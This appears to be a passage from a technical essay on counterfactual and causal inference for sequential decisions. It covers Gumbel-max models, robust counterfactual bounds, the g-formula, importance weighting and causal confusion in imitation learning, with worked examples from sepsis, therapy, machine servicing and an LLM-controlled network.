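Knowing the probability of every next state after every action isn't enough to determine what would have happened in a recorded episode if the agent had acted differently. Oberst and Sontag (2019) show this in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, using an example in which an action can lead to four next states.

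| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The record shows that the next state was 2, and the analyst wants to know what it would have been under the alternative.

A causal model has to specify how chance picks the next state. One simple way is to draw a number U evenly between 0 and 1, divide that range into one interval per state, each as long as the state's probability, and return the state whose interval contains U. With the intervals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, they are:

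| Next state | Interval under the action taken | Interval under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.25 | none |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

Since the next state was 2, U was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the same U, the alternative leads to state 3 with certainty.

If the intervals are instead in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, observing state 2 still implies that U was between 0.25 and 0.5, but state 4 now covers 0.25 to 0.75 under the alternative action. The counterfactual next state is therefore 4, again with certainty. An order that begins with state 2 gives it the interval from 0 to 0.25 under both actions, so the counterfactual next state becomes 2.

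All these orders produce the same transition probabilities, so we cannot tell them apart with any number of records. A randomised experiment doesn't help either, because each trial shows the result of only one action for its draw of U. The problem disappears only if every action has a single possible result, since there is then no noise to infer.

### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag consider the answer 3 unreasonable. Switching to the alternative leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged and makes state 3 less likely, so it shouldn't turn a 2 into a 3. They generalise this intuition into a condition called counterfactual stability. Let p_j be the probability of state j under the action taken and p′_j its probability under the alternative. If the record shows state i, the counterfactual state can be some other state j only if

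p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i.

The ratios for states 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5. Only state 4 has a higher ratio than state 2, so the counterfactual next state must be 2 or 4.

When there are only two outcomes, such as survival and death, stability is enough to give a unique answer. It implies that a treatment that raises the chance of survival never kills a patient who would have survived without it. With four outcomes, stability leaves the probabilities of 2 and 4 open. Oberst and Sontag therefore chose one particular model that satisfies it, the Gumbel-max model:

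next state = the j that maximises log P(j | s, a) + g_j.

Here s is the current state and a is the action. Each possible next state j has its own noise term g_j, drawn independently from the standard Gumbel distribution. One way to draw it is to compute −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The next state is the one with the highest total, log P(j | s, a) + g_j. Because the noise is Gumbel, each state j is chosen with probability P(j | s, a).

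A counterfactual keeps the noise terms and changes the probabilities. In the example, state 1 can no longer occur, state 2's total stays the same, state 3's total falls by 0.18, and state 4's total rises by log 2.5, or about 0.92. The outcome therefore changes to state 4 if its original total was less than 0.92 below state 2's, and otherwise remains state 2.

How often state 2 wins again depends on how often it beats every rival under both actions. It beats state j both times if g_2 exceeds g_j by at least the larger of log(p_j/p_2) and log(p′_j/p′_2). The probability that it beats every rival both times equals its probability of winning a single contest in which state 2 has a weight of 1 and each rival j has a weight equal to the larger of p_j/p_2 and p′_j/p′_2.

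| Rival | p_j / p_2 | p′_j / p′_2 | Larger ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State 3 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| State 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |

State 2 wins under both actions with probability 1/(1 + 1 + 1.2 + 2) = 1/5.2, or 0.192. It wins under the action taken with probability 0.25. Given that it won under the action taken, the probability that it also wins under the alternative is 0.192/0.25 = 0.77. State 4 wins under the alternative with the remaining probability of 0.23.

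In larger problems, analysts usually estimate these probabilities by sampling. The simplest method draws all the noise terms at random and discards every draw that doesn't reproduce the recorded next state. It keeps a quarter of the draws here, but only one in 10,000 when the recorded transition had a probability of 0.0001. A faster method uses the fact that the winning total has a standard Gumbel distribution, whichever state wins:

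1. Draw the winning total and assign it to the recorded next state.
2. Draw every other state's total from its own distribution, cut off at the winning total.
3. Subtract log P(j | s, a) from each total to recover the noise terms.
4. Add the log probabilities under the alternative action, and take the state with the highest total.

Repeating this at every step gives one complete counterfactual episode.

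Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data can't distinguish the Gumbel-max model from any other model with the same transition probabilities. So the figure of 0.77 depends on the choice of model as much as the answer 3 does.

### A treatment policy that looked better than it was

Oberst and Sontag used their model to examine a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their simulated patients had four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. At each step, the doctors could use antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and a ventilator. Patients died if at least three vital signs were out of range at once, and went home when all four were normal and treatment had stopped. A fifth of the patients had diabetes, which made their glucose fluctuate more.

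The simulated doctors knew everything about the patients and followed the best possible policy, except that they acted at random 5 per cent of the time. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 patients for up to 20 steps and removed glucose and diabetes from the records. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the remaining data and calculated the best policy for the estimated model. They designed the experiment so that this policy would be worse than the doctors', and a test on 1,000 newly simulated patients confirmed that it was.

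Standard evaluation methods, which use only the records, nevertheless rated the new policy as better. One method gives more weight to recorded episodes in which the new policy would probably have taken the same actions. Another simulates new episodes with the estimated model. The average over counterfactual episodes was just as optimistic, as expected, because Oberst and Sontag prove that averaging counterfactual rewards over all the episodes a model could have produced gives the same result as simulating the new policy in that model.

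Each counterfactual episode describes a particular patient, so doctors can compare it with that patient's full medical chart. Oberst and Sontag drew five counterfactual episodes for each patient and compared the most common outcome with what had happened. About 10 per cent of the patients had died but, according to the model, would have gone home under the new policy.

In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and all five counterfactual episodes ended in a quick discharge. Glucose problems were fairly rare, so most recorded patients whose other three vital signs were normal went home when treatment stopped. The estimated model had no glucose variable, so it predicted the same outcome for this patient.

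The counterfactual was wrong, but the patient's chart would have shown why. The error came from the estimated transition probabilities, so replacing the Gumbel-max model with another causal model would probably not have fixed it. Oberst and Sontag knew which variables they had hidden, so their study doesn't show whether doctors without that knowledge would find the problem among a hundred flagged patients.

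### Changing as few actions as possible

It is hard to learn which decisions mattered from a completely different course of treatment. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) therefore looks for the best sequence of actions that differs from the recorded one in at most k actions. It uses the Gumbel-max model to calculate P_τ, the counterfactual transition probabilities given the recorded episode τ.

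Their method is a dynamic programme, which solves the problem for the last step and then works backwards. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting from state s with at most c changes left. If a is the recorded action at that step, there are two options:

keep = R(s, a) + Σ_s′ P_τ(s′ | s, a) · h(s′, r − 1, c)
change = max over b ≠ a of [R(s, b) + Σ_s′ P_τ(s′ | s, b) · h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)].

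R is the immediate reward, and h(s, r, c) is the larger of the two values. When c is 0, only "keep" is allowed. When no steps are left, h is 0. For an episode of T steps that began in state s0, h(s0, T, k) is the best expected reward achievable with k changes.

The amount of computation grows with n²·m·T·k, where n is the number of states, m the number of actions, T the number of steps and k the number of changes. For 5 states, 11 actions, 20 steps and 3 changes, the product is 16,500, while there are more than a million ways to replace three of the 20 actions. The programme returns a policy instead of a fixed list of actions, because the state after a changed action is uncertain and the best next change may depend on it. Each simulated run of this policy gives one explanation.

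Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to 73 people with mild to moderate depression who had attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. The state was their symptom severity on a five-level scale, the action was the theme the therapist chose for the session, and the reward was higher when severity was lower. The search excluded any theme that no therapist in the data had used at that level of severity.

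With three changes allowed, most patients' expected results improved only slightly, though about 20 per cent of patients improved by more than 3 per cent. Allowing more changes made little difference. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that most therapists' choices were almost optimal. The small gains could also mean that a model with five levels of severity leaves out most of what makes a theme suitable for a patient.

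The suggested changes improved one patient's expected result by 9.5 per cent. They were mostly at steps 10, 13 and 16, beginning when the patient's depression had started to worsen again. They often replaced cognitive restructuring, which works on unhelpful thoughts, with behavioural activation, which encourages rewarding activities. A psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible, because cognitive restructuring is very difficult when symptoms are severe.

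Her opinion supports the advice, but it doesn't show that this patient would have recovered. Therapists may have chosen themes for reasons the data don't include, a problem for all explanations based on logs. Tsirtsis and colleagues warn that the results do not imply malpractice and that their usefulness depends heavily on the Gumbel-max assumption.

### When the record stops being informative

Counting changed actions can also penalize a sensible choice. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that an early change may leave the patient in a very different condition, where repeating the recorded action makes no sense. Yet repeating it counts as no change, while choosing a more suitable action uses up one of the k changes.

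Their main concern is that the recorded episode can stop influencing the counterfactual one. Suppose that at step 5 the recorded patient could have moved to state 1, 2 or 3, and moved to 2. This gives information about the noise terms g_1, g_2 and g_3. If the counterfactual patient is by then in a condition that can lead only to states 4 and 5, her next state depends on g_4 and g_5, and the record contains no information about those. The Gumbel-max model then returns the ordinary transition probabilities. The result is a forecast for anyone in that condition, though it looks specific to this patient.

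Kazemi and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the two sets of possible next states, called supports, have no states in common. This support test requires only the transition probabilities and avoids the sampling error of comparing estimated counterfactual probabilities with ordinary ones.

Requiring every step to pass the test can leave almost no alternative to the recorded path. Kazemi and colleagues therefore let the user choose a window. From any point on the counterfactual path, it must be possible to reach a step that passes the test within that many steps. They enforce this by pruning the model:

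1. List the states that could have followed each recorded state and action.
2. Search backwards for all states from which one of these can be reached within the window.
3. Delete the other states, along with any action that might lead to them.
4. Run the dynamic programme on what remains.

Near the end of the episode, where fewer steps remain than the window contains, the restriction doesn't apply.

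| States in the counterfactual model | Window of 3 | Window of 7 | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 15 | 147 | 192 |
| Epidemic | 43 | 210 | 19,355 |
| Sepsis | 14 | 4,055 | 6,996 |

A smaller model is faster to solve, but pruning can remove the better outcomes. In the grid world, the recorded agent fell into a dangerous square, and no window of six steps or fewer allowed an improvement. With a window of seven, the agent could reach the goal. Kazemi and colleagues also needed wide windows to find a better outcome for a sepsis patient who had died. For a patient who was still in treatment at the end, a window of three was enough to find the best outcome. The restriction therefore limits improvement most after a disaster, when people are most likely to want an explanation.

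In the epidemic model, the recorded policy did nothing while an infection spread from one person. Without the restriction, the single change of vaccinating that person at the start removes them from the population and ends the epidemic. The pruned models exclude this solution because it leads too far from the record. But it is a good answer to what should have been done, and the record isn't needed to predict that an epidemic ends when nobody is infected. Marking which steps are forecasts would warn the reader without hiding the solution.

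The support test also doesn't detect information lost between steps. In these models, the noise is independent across steps. If a patient responds badly to a drug at step 3, the calculation doesn't use this to predict her response at step 4 unless the state records it. An analyst who believes that patients' lasting traits affect their responses has to add those traits to the state.

### Bounds over every compatible model

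Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probability that any compatible causal model could give, rather than choosing one model. They treat each possible noise value as a table that lists the next state for every combination of state and action. A causal model assigns a probability to each table, and it is compatible if these probabilities reproduce the known transition probabilities.

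With n states and m actions, there are n^(n·m) tables. Three states and two actions give 729, and most real problems have far too many to search. Lally and colleagues prove that each bound depends only on the next-state probabilities for the recorded state and action and for the counterfactual state and action. They derive formulas that give the bounds without a search.

The formulas are simplest when the supports don't overlap. If the recorded transition had probability q and the counterfactual one has ordinary probability r, then

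lower bound = max(0, (q + r − 1)/q)
upper bound = min(1, r/q).

Suppose the recorded transition has probability q = 0.9 and the counterfactual one has probability r = 0.8. Out of 100 equally likely noise values, 90 produce the recorded transition and 80 produce the counterfactual one, so between 70 and 80 produce both. Given the record, the counterfactual probability is therefore between 70/90 ≈ 0.78 and 80/90 ≈ 0.89. The Gumbel-max model gives exactly 0.8, because the supports don't overlap. The loss of influence that Kazemi and colleagues describe therefore comes from the Gumbel-max model, and in other compatible models the record can still change the counterfactual probability. If q and r are both 0.5, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the probabilities alone don't constrain the counterfactual.

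The same is true of Oberst and Sontag's example, where the counterfactual probabilities of states 2, 3 and 4 can each be anything from 0 to 1. To narrow such bounds, Lally and colleagues assume counterfactual stability and a further condition, counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, the recorded outcome must be at least as likely in the counterfactual as it ordinarily would be, and an outcome that could have happened but didn't must be no more likely than it ordinarily would be. In the example, stability rules out state 3 and monotonicity limits state 4 to at most its ordinary probability of 0.5, so state 2 must have a probability of at least 0.5. The Gumbel-max figures of 0.77 for state 2 and 0.23 for state 4 are within these bounds.

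Lally and colleagues justify monotonicity with a case in which the Gumbel-max model raises an outcome's probability from 0.6 to 0.65, even though that outcome could have followed the recorded step and didn't. But the counterfactual state in this case has only two possible next states, and neither occurred in the record. If neither can become more likely, both must keep their ordinary probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Monotonicity then prevents the record from changing the probabilities at all, which is not obviously more realistic than a small change. Users can drop monotonicity, or both assumptions, and still have exact formulas.

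The width of the bounds depends mostly on how random the environment is. With both assumptions, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 0.08 in a fairly predictable grid world and 0.55 in a more random one. Without the assumptions, the gaps were 0.10 and 0.65. In the sepsis simulator, the gap was 0.14 either way.

Lally and colleagues used the bounds to find a policy with the best worst-case result. They compared this policy with the best policy under the Gumbel-max model, using 100 recorded episodes in each environment.

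| Average worst-case reward | Policy based on bounds | Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable grid world | 346 | 304 |
| Random grid world | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | −99 | −221 |

The policy based on bounds always does at least as well as the Gumbel-max policy in this comparison, because it maximises the quantity in the table. The size of the gap is more informative, since it shows how much can go wrong if someone relies on the Gumbel-max model and it is false. But caution can also lead to worse results. In one sepsis episode with a very bad outcome, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average over a sample of compatible models.

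### Adding the uncertainty from limited data

These bounds require exact transition probabilities, but analysts usually have to estimate them. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) first calculate a confidence interval for each transition probability. They then find bounds that hold for every set of probabilities within those intervals and every causal model that satisfies the two assumptions. If the intervals contain the true transition probabilities with 90 per cent confidence, the bounds contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least that confidence.

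In the predictable grid world, the reward a better policy would have earned was calculated for 100 recorded episodes. That policy's true average reward is 333.

| Episodes used to estimate the probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities known | 249 | 387 |

More data removes most of the statistical uncertainty, but the gap between 249 and 387 remains because it comes from not knowing the causal model. The number of episodes is also far larger than in most medical studies (the therapy data had 73).

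The method can find the smallest number of action changes that guarantees a chosen expected reward under all the remaining models. In one grid-world episode, the agent had walked into a fire. One change was enough to avoid the fire in most counterfactual episodes, but none of them reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60 per cent reached it. The number of changes needed therefore depends on which outcome counts as acceptable, and we can't tell from that number alone which action was to blame.

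The Gumbel-max model often gave fewer changes than the new robust method, especially in the predictable grid world and the aircraft task. Lally and colleagues call this an underestimate, which is right if the changes have to work under every compatible model. If the world followed the Gumbel-max model, the smaller number could be correct, and the robust method would require more changes than necessary.

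### Continuous states and actions

When a state is a measured quantity, it is sometimes possible to recover the noise exactly. Suppose the car from the earlier braking example also experiences random gusts of wind U:

next speed = speed + 3 − 5a + U.

The car was moving at 10, braked (a = 1), and then had a speed of 9. Without wind its speed would have been 8, so the wind added 1 (U = 1). If the car hadn't braked, its speed with the same wind would have been 10 + 3 + 1 = 14. Lally and colleagues mention that other researchers have built methods on bijective causal models, in which each noise value leads to a different next state, so the record identifies the noise.

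The analyst also has to assume that a higher U means a higher speed under both actions, because a one-to-one relation isn't enough by itself. As in the earlier savings example, symmetric noise could change sign with no detectable effect on the data, and if it did so whenever the car doesn't brake, the speed would have been 12. The assumption is plausible for wind, but less so for a patient's response to two different drugs.

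When actions are continuous, as insulin doses are, a programme can't try every alternative. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a method that measures how far the doses differ from the recorded ones instead of counting how many changed. The method trains a new policy to earn more reward while penalising large differences. Users can keep some decisions fixed, such as the dose when glucose falls below a threshold. In tests on a diabetes simulator and Lunar Lander, the method found a better alternative in at least half the cases.

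A higher reward in such an alternative can be attributed to the doses only if everything else happened as before. If the simulator draws new meals or measurement errors, some of the improvement may be luck. A method that starts from a real patient's record therefore still has to infer the noise.

### Changing the instruction to a language model

The same questions arise when a language model controls equipment. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, consider an operator who asks a language model to configure a mobile network. The model converts the request into settings, the network runs with them and returns measurements, and the model writes a report. The operator then wants to know what the report would have been if she had asked for something else.

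A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens, picking each one at random according to probabilities it calculates. Farzaneh and colleagues use the Gumbel-max rule to pick the tokens and save the noise, so this part of the noise is known. The Gumbel-max model therefore describes how the software works, whereas applying it to a patient requires an untestable assumption about nature.

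Farzaneh and colleagues still have to infer the network's noise, such as the users' positions and signal quality, so they train a neural network on simulated runs to estimate which noise could have produced the recorded measurements. To answer the operator's question, they rerun the language model on the new request with the saved noise, run the simulator with the new settings and the inferred noise, and have the language model write a new report.

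The test used 100 pairs of requests and a small open-weight model, Llama 3 8B. A detailed network emulator stood in for the real network, and a simplified version of the emulator served as the simulator. Rerunning the detailed emulator with the same random seed showed what would really have happened.

| Method | Error in data rate | Error in delay |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, using the simulator | 0.15 | 0.35 |
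| New run on the "real" network | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| New run in the simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The counterfactual method was more accurate than trying the new request on the "real" network, because a new run has different random conditions. Another language model, GPT-4, compared the written reports with the true one and chose the counterfactual report as the closest in 92 per cent of cases.

Because the inferred noise is uncertain, Farzaneh and colleagues' method can also return a set of reports instead of one. It keeps generating reports, discards poor ones and near-duplicates, and stops when the best is good enough. The researchers set the thresholds using 150 calibration cases, separate from the 150 test cases. They choose thresholds that make the set contain, with a specified probability, at least one report that adequately matches the true counterfactual. Calibration requires cases where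 the true counterfactual is known, which an emulator can provide but a live network can't. The guarantee therefore applies to a live network only to the extent that the emulator resembles it.

Farzaneh and colleagues leave multi-turn agents to future work. In such agents, a loss of influence would be harder to detect than in the hospital model. A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the sets of possible next tokens always overlap and the support test would never detect a problem. But once the counterfactual conversation differs from the original, the noise saved for the original's 200th token may determine a word in an unrelated sentence.

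## Explaining behaviour from logs when no experiment can be run

Sometimes an analyst who wants to know what an agent's actions achieved has only a log of states, actions and outcomes. A hospital can't treat last year's patients again, and a company may have no simulator that imitates its customers well enough to experiment on.

### A state that is both mediator and confounder

Doctors treating HIV watch the patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. A low count is a reason to start treatment, and earlier treatment changes the count. The count therefore mediates the effect of earlier treatment and confounds the effect of later treatment, which statisticians call treatment-confounder feedback. *gfoRmula* (2019), which introduces a software package for such data, warns that ordinary regression generally fails when this feedback is present.

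Suppose an agent looks after a machine. Every morning it tosses a coin to decide whether to service the machine (A1 = 1). The machine then overheats (L = 1) with probability 0.4 after a service and 0.8 without one. The agent turns on extra cooling (A2 = 1) with probability 0.9 if the machine is hot and 0.1 if it isn't. The machine finishes the day's order with probability

0.5 − 0.3·L + 0.2·A2.

Cooling therefore adds 0.20 to the chance of success. With the cooling decision held fixed, a service adds 0.3·(0.8 − 0.4) = 0.12 by preventing overheating. An analyst who doesn't know these equations has only a log, shown here for 1,000 days in the expected proportions.

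| Serviced | Hot | Days with cooling | Orders finished | Days without cooling | Orders finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 360 | 144 | 40 | 8 |
| No | No | 10 | 7 | 90 | 45 |
| Yes | Yes | 180 | 72 | 20 | 4 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 21 | 270 | 135 |

The machine finished its order on 244 of the 580 days with cooling (42 per cent) and 192 of the 420 days without it (46 per cent). Cooling appears to lower the chance of finishing by 0.04 because the agent mostly uses it on hot days.

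Comparing only days with the same temperature corrects this error. Cooling raises the success rate from 20 to 40 per cent on hot days and from 50 to 70 per cent on other days. But the same adjustment makes servicing look useless. On hot days with cooling, the machine finished 40 per cent of its orders with or without a service, and servicing also made no difference in the other three combinations of temperature and cooling. A service helps by making hot days rarer, so comparing only days with the same temperature hides its whole benefit.

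Ignoring the temperature doesn't recover the 0.12 either. The success rate was 46.4 per cent on serviced days and 40.8 per cent on the others, a difference of 0.056. This is the correct effect of a service if the agent keeps choosing the cooling as usual, which means cooling serviced machines less often. It is not the effect of a service when the cooling stays the same.

### The g-formula

James Robins, an epidemiologist, published a general solution in 1986, the g-formula. For two actions it is

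P(y | do(a1), do(a2)) = Σ_l P(l | a1) · P(y | a1, l, a2).

The g-formula averages over the temperatures that follow the chosen first action, whereas ordinary adjustment averages over the temperatures in the whole log. For example, with a service and cooling, the g-formula gives a success rate of 0.4·0.4 + 0.6·0.7 = 0.58.

| | No cooling | Cooling |
|---|---|---|
| No service | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Service | 0.38 | 0.58 |

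Cooling now adds 0.20 in each row and a service adds 0.12 in each column, which are the correct effects. The formula also works for a rule that responds to the state. For example, servicing every day and cooling only hot machines would succeed with probability 0.4·0.4 + 0.6·0.5 = 0.46.

Long episodes have too many possible histories to sum over. *A Perspective on Individualized Treatment Effects Estimation from Time-series Health Data* (2024) describes the usual alternative, which is to estimate how each state depends on the history, then simulate many patients under the chosen treatment rule. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) does this for rules about when patients should leave intensive care. At each step, the simulation draws whether the patient dies, then draws a survivor's new measurements, then applies the rule. The simulation assumes the same mechanisms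 operate at every step. Errors in the fitted equations carry over from each step to the next.

The g-formula also avoids a less obvious mistake, in which adjusting for temperature makes servicing look harmful when it has no effect. Suppose half the machines have a worn part that nobody has recorded. Machines stay cool if they are sound and serviced, and otherwise run hot. Sound machines finish 60 per cent of their orders and worn ones 20 per cent, whatever the agent does. Among hot machines, the unserviced ones are half sound and half worn, so they finish 40 per cent, while the serviced ones are all worn and finish 20 per cent. Adjusting for temperature therefore makes servicing appear to lower the success rate by 0.20.

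*A Tutorial on Doubly Robust Learning for Causal Inference* (2024) warns about this effect of adjusting for something that a treatment has changed. The worn part has no influence on the agent's decisions, but with feedback, a hidden cause can create a false correlation without affecting the action directly, as *Errors-in-variables Modeling of Personalized Treatment-Response Trajectories* (2019) notes. The g-formula gives the right answer. With a service, half the machines are hot and half are cool, so the success rate is 0.5·0.2 + 0.5·0.6 = 0.4, the same as without a service.

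### Importance weighting

The g-formula needs a model of how the world responds to actions. Importance weighting instead needs the probabilities with which the agent chose them, a contrast that *Individual causal effects from observational longitudinal studies with time-varying exposures* (2021) draws between the two methods. It counts each logged episode in proportion to how much more likely its actions would have been under the new policy:

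weight = Π_t π_new(a_t | h_t) / π_log(a_t | h_t),

where h_t is the history before the action at step t.

Take the policy of always servicing and always cooling. Days on which the agent did anything else get a weight of zero. Hot days on which it did both get 1/(0.5·0.9) = 2.22, and the other days on which it did both get 1/(0.5·0.1) = 20. The log has 72 successes of the first sort and 21 of the second, so the estimate is

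(72·2.22 + 21·20) / 1,000 = 0.58,

as before. The unweighted success rate on those days is only 44 per cent, because the agent rarely cooled a machine that wasn't hot.

Nearly three quarters of this estimate comes from 21 successful days, so a few more or fewer successes by chance would change it noticeably. Longer episodes make the problem much worse. Suppose the logged agent chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy would choose the first action 80 per cent of the time. The average squared weight is 0.8²/0.5 + 0.2²/0.5 = 1.36 for one step and 1.36^T for T steps. Dividing the number of logged episodes by 1.36^T gives roughly the number of episodes from the new policy that would be equally informative. With 10,000 logged episodes, that is about 460 for episodes of 10 steps, 21 for 20 steps, and less than one for 50 steps. Analysts often cap the largest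 weights, which makes the estimate less variable but biases it.

### What the log has to contain

Both methods assume that the log records every common cause of an action and the later results. They also assume that the logged agent sometimes took each action the new policy would take, in every state the new policy would reach.

Missing actions are fairly easy to detect. If the agent had cooled every hot machine, importance weighting would have no uncooled hot machines to weight, and the average weight, which should be about 1, would be too low. The g-formula is riskier here because a fitted equation still returns a number by extrapolating. Actions are often missing from the logs of trained agents, since many of these agents always choose the same action in the same state. An analyst can then draw conclusions only about policies that stay close to the logged one.

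Hidden common causes are much harder to detect. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of experienced doctors who choose aggressive treatment when they sense a severe condition that the records don't show. Severe cases often end badly, so the treatment looks harmful even if it helps. Data from more patients would not reduce this bias, just as more records would not have restored the glucose readings missing from the sepsis study.

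People's expectations can create the same problem. *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (2026) notes that people change how much they travel or invest based on what they expect to happen. The recorded history then depends partly on unrecorded aspects of the outcome, so adjusting for that history may not be enough.

Schulte and Poupart's lemma about holding direct causes constant implies that a log is sufficient if the analyst has all the information the logged agent acted on. In an example of theirs, a player's health affects both her decision to shoot and her chance of scoring. The player knows whether she is injured, but a coach who studies her games may not, so the same log can be sufficient for her and insufficient for the coach. Records of Go games meet the lemma's condition because both players see the whole board. Nobody can record everything a doctor acted on, but engineers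 can meet the condition for an AI agent by saving everything the agent received, including its memory.

If a hidden cause can't be ruled out, a sensitivity bound shows how strong it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Among days with the same recorded history, suppose the success rates of days with cooling and days without it would have differed by at most δ if the agent had treated them alike. If a share p of those days had cooling, the estimated success rate with cooling is wrong by at most (1 − p)·δ, and the rate without cooling by at most p·δ. The estimated effect is then wrong by at most δ, so the true effect lies between 0.20 − δ and 0.20 + δ. Cooling could fail to help only if the hidden difference were at least 20 percentage points.

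We can't estimate δ from the log, so someone who knows the machines has to judge which values are plausible. With no limit on the hidden difference, the effect of cooling could be anything from −0.53 to 0.47. For a yes-or-no result, bounds computed without such a limit always have a width of 1 and include zero. Long episodes are again harder to analyse. If hidden causes could change the probability of each action by a factor of 1.1, the weight of a 20-step episode could be wrong by a factor of 6.7.

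Another approach uses a recorded proxy for the hidden cause. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that their proxy-based method earned 65 per cent more reward under confounding, in test environments they built themselves.

### Imitators that mistake an effect for a cause

Engineers also use logs to train agents. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict an expert's action from each observation and then acts on its predictions. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

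Such a rule can be very accurate on the log. Suppose 1,000 images include ten stops, and the light in each image shows whether the driver was braking one image earlier. "Brake when the light is on" is wrong on only two images per stop, the first one and the one just after the stop ends, so it is 98 per cent accurate. But when the network drives, the light is off at first, so the car never brakes. The previous state and action are a confounder, because they affect both the light and the driver's next action.

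De Haan and colleagues tested this on five control tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the video game Pong. They trained two imitators with the same network structure on the same demonstrations, but only one was given the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a number on the screen. That imitator needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's moves better on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward when it played. Testing an imitator on more data from the same log therefore doesn't reveal the problem.

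They also cite results from an earlier driving-simulator study, which trained one network with the car's past positions and another without.

| | Without past positions | With past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Distance driven | 269 | 145 |
| Collisions | 3.38 | 6.49 |

De Haan and colleagues consider this strong evidence of causal confusion. It fits their account, though the figures alone don't show that the second network was copying its past actions.

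A standard analysis of the log failed to identify the true causes of the expert's actions in a task where a car has to climb a hill. The car's present position and speed influenced the expert's next action and the previous action did not, but all three were clearly associated with that next action. Once the previous state and action were held fixed, almost no association remained for any of them, so anyone relying on the usual independence tests would conclude that none was a cause. The present position and speed follow exactly from the previous state and action, so they add no information even though the expert uses them.

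De Haan and colleagues therefore used experiments to find the causes. They trained a single network to act with any subset of the inputs hidden, tried different subsets in the environment, and used the total rewards to estimate which inputs to keep. On the two simplest tasks, this found the right inputs within tens of episodes. On Pong and one other game, it matched an imitator that had never seen the previous action. Asking the expert what to do in selected states also worked on the simple tasks but not on the games. The method needs inputs that separate the causes from everything else, and performance fell when the researchers mixed the hill-climbing task's three variables together.

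Someone with only a log can do neither of these things, so later researchers looked for methods that need less. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) can work entirely from logs only because it assumes that the misleading variable is the previous action. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues need only to choose the state in which an episode starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple control systems.

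The problem persists in newer robots. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In one task, every training episode began with two burgers on a table, and the human operator always packed one of them first. When the researchers varied the scene, the networks failed to track which steps were complete. They had learnt a fixed link between the table's appearance and the next action.

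### Models that take their own actions as evidence

An imitator can also go wrong when the expert knew something that the log leaves out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert's choices and their results correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize.

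When the model plays by itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. It treats its own choice as if an expert had made it. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the choice and o the result. Conditioning on the choice gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

Treating the choice as an intervention removes the middle factor, P(a | θ), because the model had no access to θ when it selected the action. The model can then learn about θ from the results of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

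Ortega and colleagues use five slot machines to show what happens over many steps. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert chooses the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If a model conditions on its own choice, each choice raises the odds that the chosen machine is the best by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure to pay divides the odds by 3, so even a losing choice doubles them, and the model becomes more confident in a machine that keeps losing. In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, the model settled mostly on a wrong machine when it conditioned on its choices. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three.

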